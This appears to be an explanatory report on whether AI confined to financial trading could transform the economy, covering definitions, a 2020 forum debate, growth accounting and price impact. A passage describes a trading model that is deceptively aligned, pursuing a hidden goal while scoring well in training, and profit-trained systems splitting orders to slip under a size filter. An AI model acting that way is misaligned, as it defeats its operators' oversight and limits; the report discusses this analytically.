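# Could AI confined to one industry transform the economy? Financial trading as the test case

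## What "narrow" and "transformative" mean, and how the dispute began

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and other financial assets. Many firms that do this use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work, often to forecast prices. People who study the long-run effects of AI have used such firms as a test case. Suppose a trading firm leads the world in AI, ahead of every laboratory that builds chatbots or research tools, and its systems only trade. Could they still change the world as much as the industrial revolution did?

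Few people would ask whether a chess program could transform the economy. Trading is a harder case, because market prices affect what companies and governments pay to borrow, and because a successful trader makes money that can be spent on other things. Still, a trading system doesn't produce steel or cure disease, so it is fair to doubt that one could transform the economy.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards a numerical reward. A trading system trained this way takes in the state of the market and of its own account, places orders, and receives a number in return. Training makes the choices that brought high numbers more likely. The system's makers can define the reward as the change in the account's value after costs. If V(t) is that value at step t, the reward for the step is V(t+1) − V(t), and over T steps the rewards add up to V(T) − V(0), which is the total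 profit. (A real firm would also subtract something for risk.) So the training signal and the firm's commercial aim are nearly the same number, which is rare outside finance. In many trading systems, though, the part that learns only forecasts prices. It is scored on how far each forecast missed, and ordinary code turns the forecasts into orders.

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt. The usual example is a large language model, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word and then train further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions. The same model can summarise a contract, write software or comment on a company's accounts.

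### Four limits that all go by the name "narrow"

A trading AI sounds narrow by definition. But people use the word for at least four different limits:

- the system has few abilities, and would fail at other work even if someone gave it the chance;
- its makers trained it towards one goal, such as profit, whatever else it became able to do on the way;
- its operators permit it only a few actions, such as placing and cancelling orders;
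- only one industry uses it.

Three imaginary systems show how much these can differ. The first is an order-execution algorithm, which splits an instruction to sell, say, a million shares into small orders over the day so that the selling pushes the price down less. The second is a language model whose operators let it place trades and do nothing else. The third is a world-modelling system whose only reward is profit. While earning that reward, it has built a detailed internal model of harvests, elections, central banks and chip factories, since all of them move prices.

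| System | Abilities | Training goal | Permissions | Industry of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-execution algorithm | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Language model that may only trade | Broad | Broad | Narrow | Narrow for this copy; other copies may work anywhere |
| World-modelling system with profit as its reward | Broad | Narrow | Narrow, if the firm allows only orders | Narrow |

Only the execution algorithm is narrow in every sense. Most people picture that system when they dismiss the trading case, and they are surely right about it.

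The world-modelling system is hard to classify as narrow. Its goal is a single number, but next-word prediction also comes down to a single number, and developers got broad abilities out of it because predicting words well takes knowledge of many subjects. A system with a narrow goal can therefore have broad abilities. It is much less certain that pursuing trading profit would produce such a system.

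The limits also differ in how easy they are to remove. A firm can widen a language model's permissions in an afternoon by connecting it to email or a bank account, and the developer can sell the same model to a hospital the next day. Nobody can extend the execution algorithm this way, because it has no other abilities.

A limit on a system's permissions can be built into the system or imposed from outside. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...*, gives the example of a chess program that considers only legal moves. Such a program will never try to hack its way out of the game or unsettle its opponent with insults, although either might win it more games. Today's chess programs work this way and play far better than any human, so a system can be very strong within a small set of actions. A trading firm could likewise build a system that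 chooses only among valid orders. Or it could take a system that plans more widely and use an external filter to block everything except orders. This arrangement is weaker because, if the filter stops any order above a certain size, training for profit will favour sending two orders just below it.

The chess comparison is weak in one respect, because limiting what an AI may do in a market does not confine its effects to that market. Unlike a legal chess move, which changes only the position on the board, a legal order changes a price. This affects people who have never heard of the firm but who hold the asset, borrow against it or plan a factory around it.

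### What counts as transformative

In the 2020 debate, "transformative AI" means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The definition specifies only the size of the effect, not how the AI works, how many things it can do or whether the change is good.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the comparison to the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 wrote of a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. They prefer "transformative AI" to "human-level AI" because a system could have enormous effects on society without matching human thought in every area. A narrow system could therefore qualify in principle, so the fact that the trading firm's AI only trades doesn't rule it out.

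The bar is still very high. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot rough measures of world output and the capacity to make war over four thousand years, and both turn sharply upwards at the industrial revolution. They judge that neither electricity nor the internal combustion engine altered the course of civilisation as deeply on its own, though both changed daily life almost everywhere.

Other writers have defined "transformative" differently, and whether a trading AI qualifies depends on the definition. Allan Dafoe's 2018 definition covers radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. A trading AI that moved a large part of the world's wealth into one firm's accounts would meet it, even if it added nothing to output. Michael Horowitz, also in 2018, used the word for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human at practically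 everything). His definition excludes both an AI with narrow abilities and a superintelligent trader.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose three levels of transformative AI. All three require change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. The levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life change) and extremity (how much they change).

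| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain or sector, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society, with a pervasive rise in productivity as one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress and well-being themselves shift radically, or trends that seemed irreversible turn round | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

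"Transformative AI" in the 2020 debate corresponds to the highest level here, "radically transformative". From this point on, this report uses "transformative" in the 2020 sense.

A trading AI could fairly easily reach the lowest level, which is irreversible change in one domain. It would do so if it permanently changed how markets set prices, so that no exchange could go back to the old way. Nuclear weapons support the idea that a narrow technology can matter enormously, since they have few uses but permanently altered the calculations of great powers. But a technology can also reach the lowest level and stay there. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that nuclear weapons do not seem to have led, at least directly, to more broadly transformative technologies.

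They also note that there is no clear evidence that any single technology has ever brought about change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which counts against the trading firm. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, perhaps in combination with other social conditions. They suggest AI might bring about such change through systems that perform most economically relevant tasks, either as one human-level intelligence or as many separate services, or by automating large parts of science. One kind of AI used in one industry falls far short of both.

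An earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), defines transformative AI as AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. Many separate narrow services can meet this definition together even if none of them could alone. One system might draft contracts, another drive trucks and a third read X-rays, and with enough such systems the total would pass one half.

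The researchers put their questions to people attending three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, and 164 people completed the survey. The word "transformative" did not appear in it. Respondents instead estimated when AI would be able to do a given share of "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. Tasks are smaller than jobs: an AI might do half of what a lawyer does and replace no lawyer. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI systems could collectively do half of these tasks within 10 years, and 90% of them within 25 years. For a single broadly capable system that could do 90% of the tasks, the median was 32.5 years. As dates these are old guesses. But they show that the experts found it natural to expect a large collection of narrow systems some years before one system of equal reach. (For 99% of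 tasks the gap vanished, with a median of 50 years for both.)

This gives the trading case limited support, because the survey's definition lets narrow AI be transformative by adding up across industries, while the trading firm is assumed to stay in one. Trading and related work make up a small part of paid work, so a firm that automated every trader in the world would still be far below half of paid work. The definition is also about replacing people, while the survey's questions are about what would be feasible, and a machine may be able to do a task for years before anyone uses it for that task.

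Gruetzemacher and colleagues also blur two of the four senses of "narrow". They define a narrow system as one that people created specifically for a task or class of tasks, and a broadly capable system as a single algorithm that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The dispute arose over the world-modelling trader, which fits both definitions because its makers built it for one purpose and it could perhaps serve many.

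### The exchange under Alignment Newsletter 121

In 2020, much of the argument about transformative AI was about when it would arrive. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls that she worked on a draft report about "biological anchors" from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted it on LessWrong that September. At the time, she estimated roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Her method uses the human brain to estimate how much computation a powerful AI would need. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the later steps, which are to estimate the computation needed to train such a system with current methods, lower that estimate to account for expected improvements in algorithms, and work out when an AI company could afford it, given cheaper computing, a growing economy and a rising share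 of investment going to AI. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (an essay with the same main title as the survey), considered this the best available way to reach a "best guess", though less trustworthy than simpler forecasts such as models of the spread of COVID-19.

None of those steps depends on what the company sells. By this arithmetic, a rich enough trading firm could pay for the decisive training run, just as a laboratory could. The method gives a date without specifying the pathway, which is the sequence of developments by which AI becomes transformative, including who builds it and for what use.

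Shah (2020), in *Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors*, covered the draft in issue 121 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. In the comments, two people argued about pathways. This report calls the one who gave the trading firm as an example the proposer, and the other the sceptic.

The dispute began with a remark that a developer has to make sure its model is aligned, robust and reliable, at least if it wants to deploy the model and get economic value from it. "Aligned" here means that the model pursues what its makers intend, and "robust" means that it keeps behaving well in unfamiliar conditions. If the remark is right, commercial interest will lead developers to do much of the work needed to make models safe, because unsafe models are unprofitable.

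The proposer denied this for some industries, arguing that a model there can have economic value as long as it is "inner aligned", which means that the goal it really pursues matches its training signal. The model can even be deceptively aligned, which means that it pursues some other goal and scores well in training because doing so serves that goal. Two conditions must hold. The industry must have a usable training signal that corresponds to economic value, such as a trading company's net income, the time users spend on a social media platform or a listed company's share price, and the economic damage from bad behaviour must have a limit. The proposer thought that trading meets the second condition if the firm designs its system so that no single trade can lose very much.

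The sceptic agreed that the point held for ordinary software but thought it irrelevant. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that banks and insurers have used for decades, has had plenty of economic value, and asking whether it is aligned hardly makes sense. The remark had been about transformative AI, which could almost certainly do unlimited damage.

The proposer answered that the two cases could be one, because transformative AI might come out of a trading company. Such a company could contain the everyday risks by letting its AI systems control only a fraction of its fund. If that fraction were 2%, an invented figure, and the firm used no borrowed money, a complete failure would cost it 2% of the fund. This cap limits only the firm's own trading losses, not losses to anyone else. The true risk would include an existential catastrophe, meaning the end of humanity or the permanent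 ruin of its prospects, and the proposer saw no clear reason to expect that the systems would start to lose money before things went that far.

The sceptic then predicted flatly that an algorithmic trading system would not lead to transformative AI, and could see no way for it to have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Such a system could reshape the world if it were a nearly all-knowing superintelligence, of the kind that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has described. But its makers would have to believe that it was not one, since otherwise they would not have assumed that their losses had a limit. The sceptic thought both the superintelligence and the researchers' enormous misjudgement of it unlikely.

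The proposer replied with a more careful version of the claim, about "safety-indifferent" AI research, which spends on safety only where this raises the developer's own expected profit. If a trading company led in AI, putting more money into such research could keep looking profitable in expectation until either a catastrophe happened or the danger of one had passed for good. The proposer added that this could hold whatever the researchers observed, believed or did in particular situations.

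That last addition goes too far. Whether an investment looks profitable depends on what somebody believes, and a manager who expected the system to destroy the company next year would not expect to profit from it. A more modest reading avoids this problem. The firm's results could stay good right up to the disaster, so falling earnings would not give it a commercial reason to stop, even if some of its researchers were worried. The exchange does not settle whether real trading firms have incentives like these.

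Read this way, the two people hardly contradicted each other. The proposer claimed only that if a trading firm leads, profit *need not* act as a brake. The sceptic was judging how likely such a firm was to reach transformative AI at all. Both could be right, since a trading firm may be unlikely to lead, and profit may still fail to act as a brake if one does.

Of the two judgements, the sceptic's matters more for deciding how seriously to take the case, but the sceptic considered only one pathway. In it, a trading system becomes a superintelligence without its makers noticing, which the sceptic found improbable. Several other pathways don't require superintelligence. Better trading might raise output in the rest of the economy by directing capital to better uses. A firm might make so much money that what it bought with its profits mattered more than its trades. A failure that spread from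 the markets into the wider economy could also qualify if it were large and lasting enough, because the definition of transformative AI covers harm as well as benefit.

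## How much a more productive trading industry would add to total output

Higher output is the most ordinary of these pathways. AI makes the trading industry better at its work, and everyone who depends on that work gains. Economists have a standard way to estimate the gain, based on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. They multiply the industry's sales share, which is its sales divided by GDP, by the rise in its productivity, which is the extra output it gets from the same inputs. The result is roughly the rise in productivity of the whole economy. If the economy's labour and capital stay the same, total output rises by the same percentage.

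In symbols, d log Y = λ · d log A, where Y is total output, A is the industry's productivity, λ is its sales as a share of GDP, and "d log" means a small proportional change. If an industry with sales equal to 2% of GDP becomes 10% more productive, total output rises by 0.2%. The weight is the industry's sales, not just its wages and profits, because a more productive firm needs less of every input to produce the same output, including what it buys from other firms.

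Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, derive the theorem from the assumption that the economy is efficient, so that labour and materials already go where they are worth most. A small improvement in one industry may lead to reshuffling elsewhere, but the reshuffling adds almost nothing to output because labour and materials were already well used. The theorem therefore applies regardless of who buys from whom or how easily one product can replace another. It holds only if the improvement is small and prices measure what things are worth to society. An AI that transformed trading would be a large improvement, and it is doubtful that trading profits measure trading's value to society.

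### The same sum for AI in every industry

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of the theorem to AI in the economy as a whole. He divides the economy into tasks instead of industries. The gain is then the share of GDP that comes from tasks affected by AI, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write the sum as four factors:

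gain over ten years = (share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI) × (share of those tasks where using AI pays) × (saving in labour cost) × (labour's share of the cost)

Multiplying the four factors (19.9%, 23%, 27% and 0.57) gives Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. That is very low for a technology that many people expect to transform the economy.

Aghion and Bunel accept the formula but dispute the inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, and they expect computing to get cheaper by about 22% a year, which would raise the figure to about 50% within ten years. Another study, which looks at the abilities jobs require instead of lists of tasks, puts the exposed share at about 60%. They also include an experiment with programmers that Acemoglu left out, which raises the average saving from 27% to 40%. Their preferred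 inputs give 0.68 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure, and the range of inputs they consider plausible gives 0.07 to 1.24.

Other estimates vary as widely. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) started from 100,000 conversations with its model, Claude. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes each on average without help, and that it had cut that time by about 80%. Anthropic extrapolated this to 1.8 points of extra labour productivity growth a year in the United States. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company later halved the figure to account for tasks at which Claude fails. *AI Economics* (2026) finds that Anthropic and Acemoglu use the same accounting framework but disagree about what AI does when people use it. Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial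 Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking*, a report to the G7 governments, give a range of 0.1 to 1.2 points across the literature. Most of these figures rest on tests of models from 2023 to 2025, and newer models can do more, so the method is more useful here than the forecasts.

All of these estimates add up savings from tasks throughout the economy, and a trading industry can contribute only its own part. Even if AI did all the work of an industry that makes up 2% of GDP, and did it for free, the result would be a one-time saving of 2% of GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 0.2 points of growth a year. Aghion and Bunel find that productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 points a year higher in the 1920s, when factories reorganised around electric motors, than before the First World War. In the United States, it was 0.8 points a year higher during the spread of information technology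 from 1996 to 2007 than in the decade before. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that electricity was less transformative than the industrial revolution.

This calculation, though, includes only what people save on the trading services they already buy. If those services became almost free, people might buy far more of them and gain from that as well.

### When the improvement is very large

Baqaee and Farhi use Walmart and electricity to introduce the problem. Each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so under Hulten's theorem shocks of the same size to either should matter equally. But almost anyone would expect losing half the electricity supply to do much more damage than losing half of Walmart, because shoppers can go to another shop, while most factories and offices have nothing to use in place of electricity.

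The difference is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one product can replace another. Specifically, it is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities people buy when the ratio of the prices changes by 1%. Products are complements if the elasticity is below one, meaning people need some of each, and substitutes if it is above one, meaning people readily switch to whichever gets cheaper.

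The elasticity matters because it determines what happens to the sales share as the industry improves. In the simplest economy that Baqaee and Farhi consider, each industry keeps its own workers and sells directly to households. If e is the elasticity, the share changes like this:

dλ / d log A = λ(1 − λ)(1 − 1/e)

If e is below one, the right-hand side is negative. The price of the industry's product falls faster than the quantity rises, so people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and each further improvement adds less to total output. If e is exactly one, the share stays the same and Hulten's theorem is exact for changes of any size. If e is above one, the share grows and each further improvement adds more.

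These effects are large enough to see in economic history. During the oil crises, spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, while production fell about 13% below its trend. Multiplying that fall by the 1972 share gives an estimated loss of 0.23% of world output. Baqaee and Farhi instead use the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, which gives 0.61%. The same mechanism slows long-run growth. If every US industry had kept its 1948 share of spending, economy-wide productivity would have risen by 87% by 2014. It rose by only 68% because spending moved towards the industries that improved least, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

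For an enormous gain, even the corrected estimate breaks down. Give an industry a share of 1% and an elasticity of 0.5, let its productivity rise 10,000-fold, and the corrected formula has total output *falling* by 28%, which is absurd. The same simple economy also has an exact solution, however:

Y = [s·A^((e−1)/e) + (1−s)]^(e/(e−1))

Total output Y and the industry's productivity A both start at 1, and s is the industry's initial share. Labour and other inputs stay where they are. At e = 1 the formula becomes Y = A^s. The calculations in the following table, and all later ones that use the formula, are this report's own and assume an industry with a share of 1%.

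| Rise in the industry's productivity | Gain in total output, e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Tenfold | 0.9% | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 10,000-fold | 1.0% | 9.6% | about fourfold |
| Without limit | 1.0% | no limit | no limit |

The elasticity hardly matters when productivity doubles, but it largely determines the gain in output when productivity rises 10,000-fold. The left-hand column stops at 1% because at e = 0.5 the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(s/A + 1 − s). As A grows, s/A approaches zero and Y approaches 1/(1 − s), or 1.0101. The gain is limited because the other 99% of the economy still costs as much to produce as before, even when the industry's product is almost free.

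Holding inputs fixed is a strong assumption over decades, since traders replaced by machines would find other work. Baqaee and Farhi also solve the case where workers move freely, and their result amounts to Y = [s·A^(e−1) + (1−s)]^(1/(e−1)). Free movement makes the elasticity, e, matter more. At e = 0.5 the ceiling rises from 1% to 2%, because workers leave trading and produce something else. At e = 2 the 10,000-fold improvement multiplies output by about 100 instead of four, because workers move into trading.

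### Which elasticity suits trading

With an elasticity of 2, the trading industry's share of sales rises from 1% to 50% in the case where output rises fourfold. People would be spending half of their income on trading services, and would feel four times as rich because they had so many of them. That is hard to believe of trading, because accurate bond prices don't feed or house anyone, and nobody would give up medical care for a narrower gap between buying and selling prices.

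The general evidence also points to an elasticity below one. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies of production networks which find that, over a few years, firms can barely replace one kind of input with another. Their own model of the US economy sets the elasticity at 0.5 in production and 0.9 in consumption. These figures are for industries in general, and trading could be an exception. But trading mostly serves other activities. For example, it helps a company raise money for a factory, or a pension fund turn shares into cash. The more trading resembles an input of this kind, the lower its elasticity is likely to be.

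A single trading firm's growth is a poor measure of the value of trading as a whole. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within an industry are usually good substitutes for one another, even where the industries are complements. A trading firm with the best AI could therefore take almost all of its rivals' business and grow a hundredfold. That growth would matter for the separate question of how much profit the firm could accumulate.

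Jones and Tonetti (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a paper they still call preliminary. Their model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, which makes every task a "weak link". Even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the scarcest task holds back the rest. They calculate that if machines had improved at their actual pace but taken on no new tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth in the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the growth therefore came from giving machines new tasks, and much less from improving them at old ones.

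This weakens the case that AI confined to trading could transform the economy. A firm whose AI gets steadily better at trading, and never does anything else, is relying on a kind of improvement that contributed little in the past. In Jones and Tonetti's most extreme simulation, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes eventually explode around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links.

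### How large the industry is

The 1% share was a round number. In recent US national accounts, the industry group that covers securities, commodity contracts and investments produces 1 to 2% of GDP, and finance and insurance as a whole produce roughly 7 to 8%. In the next table, both shares are rounded up and productivity rises 10,000-fold.

| Industry | Share used | Gain in output, e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
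|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities trading and investment | 2% | 2.0% | 20% | about ninefold |
| All finance and insurance | 8% | 8.7% | about twofold | about eightyfold |

The national accounts measure value added, which excludes what the industry buys from other firms, so the sales shares used in Hulten's theorem are higher. Doubling both weights, to 4% and 16%, would be generous, and at e = 0.5 it would give gains of 4.2% and 19%. By comparison, the industrial revolution and the growth that followed raised income per person more than tenfold in the countries that industrialised first.

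The first row fits the trading firm better than the second, because most of finance is lending, insurance, payments and running accounts, and a system that only trades would do none of these. Even the first row is too broad, since it includes people who advise on mergers or manage families' savings.

### What trading produces for other people

The calculation so far treats the industry's income as the value of what it produces. This is reasonable for a bakery, because customers pay for bread they want. A trader's profit may also be payment for a service. For example, someone who stands ready to buy shares at any moment lets other people sell when they need the money. But the profit may also come from another trader's loss, with nothing produced, and then Hulten's theorem gives trading too much weight.

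The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished discovery from foreknowledge in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). Discovery is finding out something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a way to make a stronger alloy. Foreknowledge is learning early what everybody will soon know anyway. Suppose a trader learns on Monday that the wheat harvest has failed, a day before the government announces it. The trader buys wheat and profits when the price jumps on Tuesday. That profit comes from the people who sold on Monday. Whatever the trader spent to get the news early was a waste for society, because there is no more wheat than before.

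This conclusion assumes that nobody can change production in response to the news. If farmers learn of a coming shortage before they plant, they can plant more wheat, so the information has social as well as private value. The two values can still differ widely, because the trader's reward depends on how far the price moves and how much the trader can buy beforehand, and neither has much to do with how much extra wheat gets planted. Hirshleifer also pointed out that early news can do harm. For example, if everyone knows which house will burn down, its owner can't buy insurance.

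Traders' foreknowledge gets into prices, which other people can use. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how far this can go in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, traders can learn part of an asset's future return by paying a cost c, and the rest is chance. Those who pay trade on what they learn, which moves the price and partly reveals the information to everyone else. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay c, since they could get the same information from the price for free. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information, and paying would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, some traders pay and others don't, and random changes in supply prevent those who don't from inferring the information exactly from the price.

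The condition for this balance is fairly simple. If a is the traders' aversion to risk, then:

Var(return | price) = exp(2ac) · Var(return | information)

The left side is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees only the price, and the variance on the right is what remains for someone who has paid for information. The factor exp(2ac) is above one whenever information costs anything, and the resulting gap compensates informed traders for that cost. An AI that made information cheaper would lower c and make prices more accurate, whether or not the trading firm cared about accuracy. But no matter how cheap information gets, the price cannot reflect more than the best-informed traders know.

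A trading AI would probably improve prices. The value of this depends on how much earlier prices become correct and who can use them. A price that becomes correct a millisecond sooner doesn't help a company decide whether to build a factory.

### What traders earn from speed, and what finance costs

Some trading firms compete at this timescale. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured what they earn in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). If public news makes a standing offer to sell a share too cheap, several firms rush to buy at the old price, while the firm that made the offer rushes to cancel it. Ordinary market data contain only the winner's trade. The researchers obtained every message that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange over about nine weeks in 2015, including the failed attempts, which show who lost the races.

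A share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the exchange, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. The average prize was about half the smallest step by which a price can move. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of roughly 0.005% on trading, and that a market design without them would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. Across the world's stock markets, the sums at stake come to about $5 billion a year.

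This is close to a pure case of Hirshleifer's foreknowledge, since the news was public and everyone would have known it almost at once. A firm that used AI to win more races would increase its own income without producing anything for other people. The sum is also small, since $5 billion is less than 0.005% of world output, which is over $100 trillion a year. But the study covers only profits from speed. Firms also earn money by forecasting prices over days or months, and some of those forecasts may help direct investment.

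Thomas Philippon measured the cost of finance in *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (2015). Suppose a company pays 7% a year to borrow, and the savers whose money it uses receive 5%. The other 2% is the income of the banks, funds and brokers in between. Philippon estimated this cost for the entire US economy by dividing the finance industry's income by the debt, equity and deposits it manages. The cost stayed between 1.5% and 2% for about 130 years, even though finance eagerly adopted the telegraph, the telephone and the computer during that time. *The FinTech Opportunity* (2016), also by Philippon, extended the argument past the 2008 financial crisis and found that financial services were still surprisingly expensive. Guillaume Bazot has found similar costs in Germany, France and Britain.

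Finance may have improved even though its unit cost stayed constant, because it may have taken on harder work, such as lending to young companies with no assets to pledge. Philippon adjusts for such changes and finds that they matter, but the adjusted cost still shows no large fall. Trading has become much cheaper for ordinary investors, so the saving must have gone into other fees, higher pay or more trading. Better information technology in finance therefore doesn't necessarily make finance cheaper for everyone else.

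In Philippon's figures, finance's share of US income was high in the 1920s, low in the 1960s and high again after 1980. The recent rise gives little reason to think that the elasticity is above one, or that very cheap trading would come to dominate the economy. If the unit cost hardly fell, people were not spending more on finance because computers had made it much cheaper. Philippon attributes most of the changes in the share to changes in the quantity of assets that the industry manages.

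### Could better prices raise output everywhere?

All of this may miss the main service that markets provide, which is to condense scattered information into prices that guide scarce resources to where they are needed. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), compares finance to a brain, whose worth isn't measured by its share of the body's weight. The trading industry's share of total output may be a similarly poor measure of its value. If a trading AI made the prices of all shares, bonds and commodities much more accurate, capital would flow to better projects in every industry, and the benefit would appear in the output of farms and factories rather than in traders' income.

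Hulten's theorem cannot rule out large gains from better prices, because it assumes that resources already go where they are worth most. If they don't, better prices could bring gains that the industry's share of sales doesn't measure. An economy's dependence on its markets doesn't by itself imply such gains, because dependence of the kind seen with electricity mostly makes failure more damaging. In the formula with e = 0.5 and a share of 1%, an unlimited improvement in the industry's productivity adds 1% to output, while a fall to a hundredth of its former level cuts output in half. The gain can be large only if bad prices cause capital to be badly allocated today.

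The evidence on the first point is quite favourable. In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated how much output is lost when labour and capital are in the wrong factories. In an efficient economy, an extra machine or worker would add the same revenue in every factory, since otherwise it would pay to move it. The differences between factories therefore indicate the size of the loss. Hsieh and Klenow calculated that a perfect allocation within each industry would raise manufacturing productivity by roughly 85 to 115% in China, 100 to 130% in India and 30 to 45% in the United States, depending on the year. Doubling manufacturing productivity in the world's two most populous countries would be a very large gain.

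Part of the spread came from errors in the data. A factory that overstates its revenue looks as if it should have more machines. Mark Bils, Klenow and Cian Ruane corrected for this in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (2021), and the potential gains fell by 20% in India and 60% in the United States. If the same 60% cut applied to Hsieh and Klenow's American figures, which is only a rough assumption, a potential gain of about 12 to 18% would remain.

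Much of the remainder has little to do with prices on financial markets. Taxes, licences, favours to state-owned companies, and the cost and delay of moving resources all keep them in the wrong place. An investor may know that a factory should have more capital but be unable to provide it. Most factories also belong to companies that have no share price.

In *Information, Misallocation, and Aggregate Productivity* (2016), Joel David, Hugo Hopenhayn and Venky Venkateswaran isolated the part that comes from poor information. In their model, managers decide how much to invest before they know how productive the firm will be. They can draw on their own knowledge of the business and on the firm's share price, which mixes information with noise. The researchers combined company accounts with share prices in the United States, China and India. From how investment, share prices and later productivity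 moved together, they inferred how much managers knew and how much of it they could have learned from the market.

"Information, Misallocation, and Aggregate Productivity" estimates that poor information lowers productivity by 7 to 10% and output by 10 to 14% in China and India. The losses in the United States are smaller but still significant. Managers get most of their information from inside the firm and learn little from financial markets, even in the United States, which has the most developed stock market of the three.

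This result may mean that share prices are inherently of little use to managers, in which case better ones won't help. Or managers may get little from them because they are noisy, in which case a superb trading AI could help by removing the noise. If such an AI removed the whole loss from poor information, output would rise by something like 10 to 14% in China and India, and by less in the United States. After this one-time rise, output would grow at its old pace unless the better prices also sped up research. The gain could be larger, because these figures assume that poor information affects only investment. When David and colleagues assume that firms also hire workers without knowing how productive the firms themselves will be, the losses are substantially higher. But to remove those losses, the AI would have to predict each firm's prospects better than its own managers do, and the managers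 would have to trust the share price over their own judgement.

A trading firm would also have to want this kind of knowledge. Aldasoro and colleagues observe that AI now has an advantage over people mainly where feedback is fast and digital data are plentiful, which is why autonomous systems have spread furthest in high-frequency trading. They think longer-term markets may follow as capabilities improve. For now, AI is best suited to trading at the timescale of the London races, while the investments that matter most for output take years to succeed or fail. Training on profit works well when a system can make a million trades and see the result of each, but much less well when it has to judge whether a new kind of battery factory will be profitable in 2040.

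The two scenarios in the BIS paper don't support the contrary case either, although the paper's comparison with a brain is the best statement of that case. In the optimistic scenario, AI raises productivity moderately, by different amounts in different industries. Aldasoro and colleagues cite evidence for this from customer support, programming and other professional work. The gains make debts easier to repay, and banks and markets help to move resources between industries as some jobs disappear. In the disruptive scenario, AI agents can do virtually all the work that people do, and output grows rapidly because labour is no longer scarce. Wages collapse relative to the income from capital, old companies lose business to new ones, and interest rates may rise tenfold. Households and firms default on their loans, and the losses reach the banks.

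In both scenarios the shock begins in the wider economy and spreads to finance. Aldasoro and colleagues describe the same sequence in the 1920s, when machines displaced more than 10% of the American workforce from farming and the resulting mortgage defaults played an important part in the crisis of 1929. Tractors, rather than any change in finance, produced the productivity gains in that case.

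## How much money an AI trader could make

Even if better trading adds little to total output, it could make the firm with the best AI extremely rich. For that to happen, the AI would have to forecast prices better than other traders. The firm would then have to bet enough on those forecasts, keep and reinvest the profits, and use them to gain control of real resources such as factories, computers and skilled people.

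Forecasts can only be so accurate, because prices move partly on events that nobody can foresee. But long before a firm's forecasts got that good, it would reach a limit on how much it could bet, because large orders move prices against the trader. Researchers have measured this limit on bets with unusual precision.

### How a large order moves the price

Suppose a firm wants to buy a million shares. It buys first from whoever asks the lowest price, and then has to pay more to persuade others to sell. By the end of the order the price has risen, and the firm's own buying caused the rise. This is price impact. On average, it follows a simple rule called the square-root law:

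I = Y · σ · √(Q/V)

Here I is the percentage the price moves between the start and end of the order, Q is the size of the order, and V is the asset's total daily trading volume. The daily volatility, σ, is the typical size of the price's movement within a day, and Y is a constant near one. If people trade $1 billion of a share each day and its daily volatility is 2%, a $10 million order moves the price by about 0.2%, and a $40 million order by about 0.4%.

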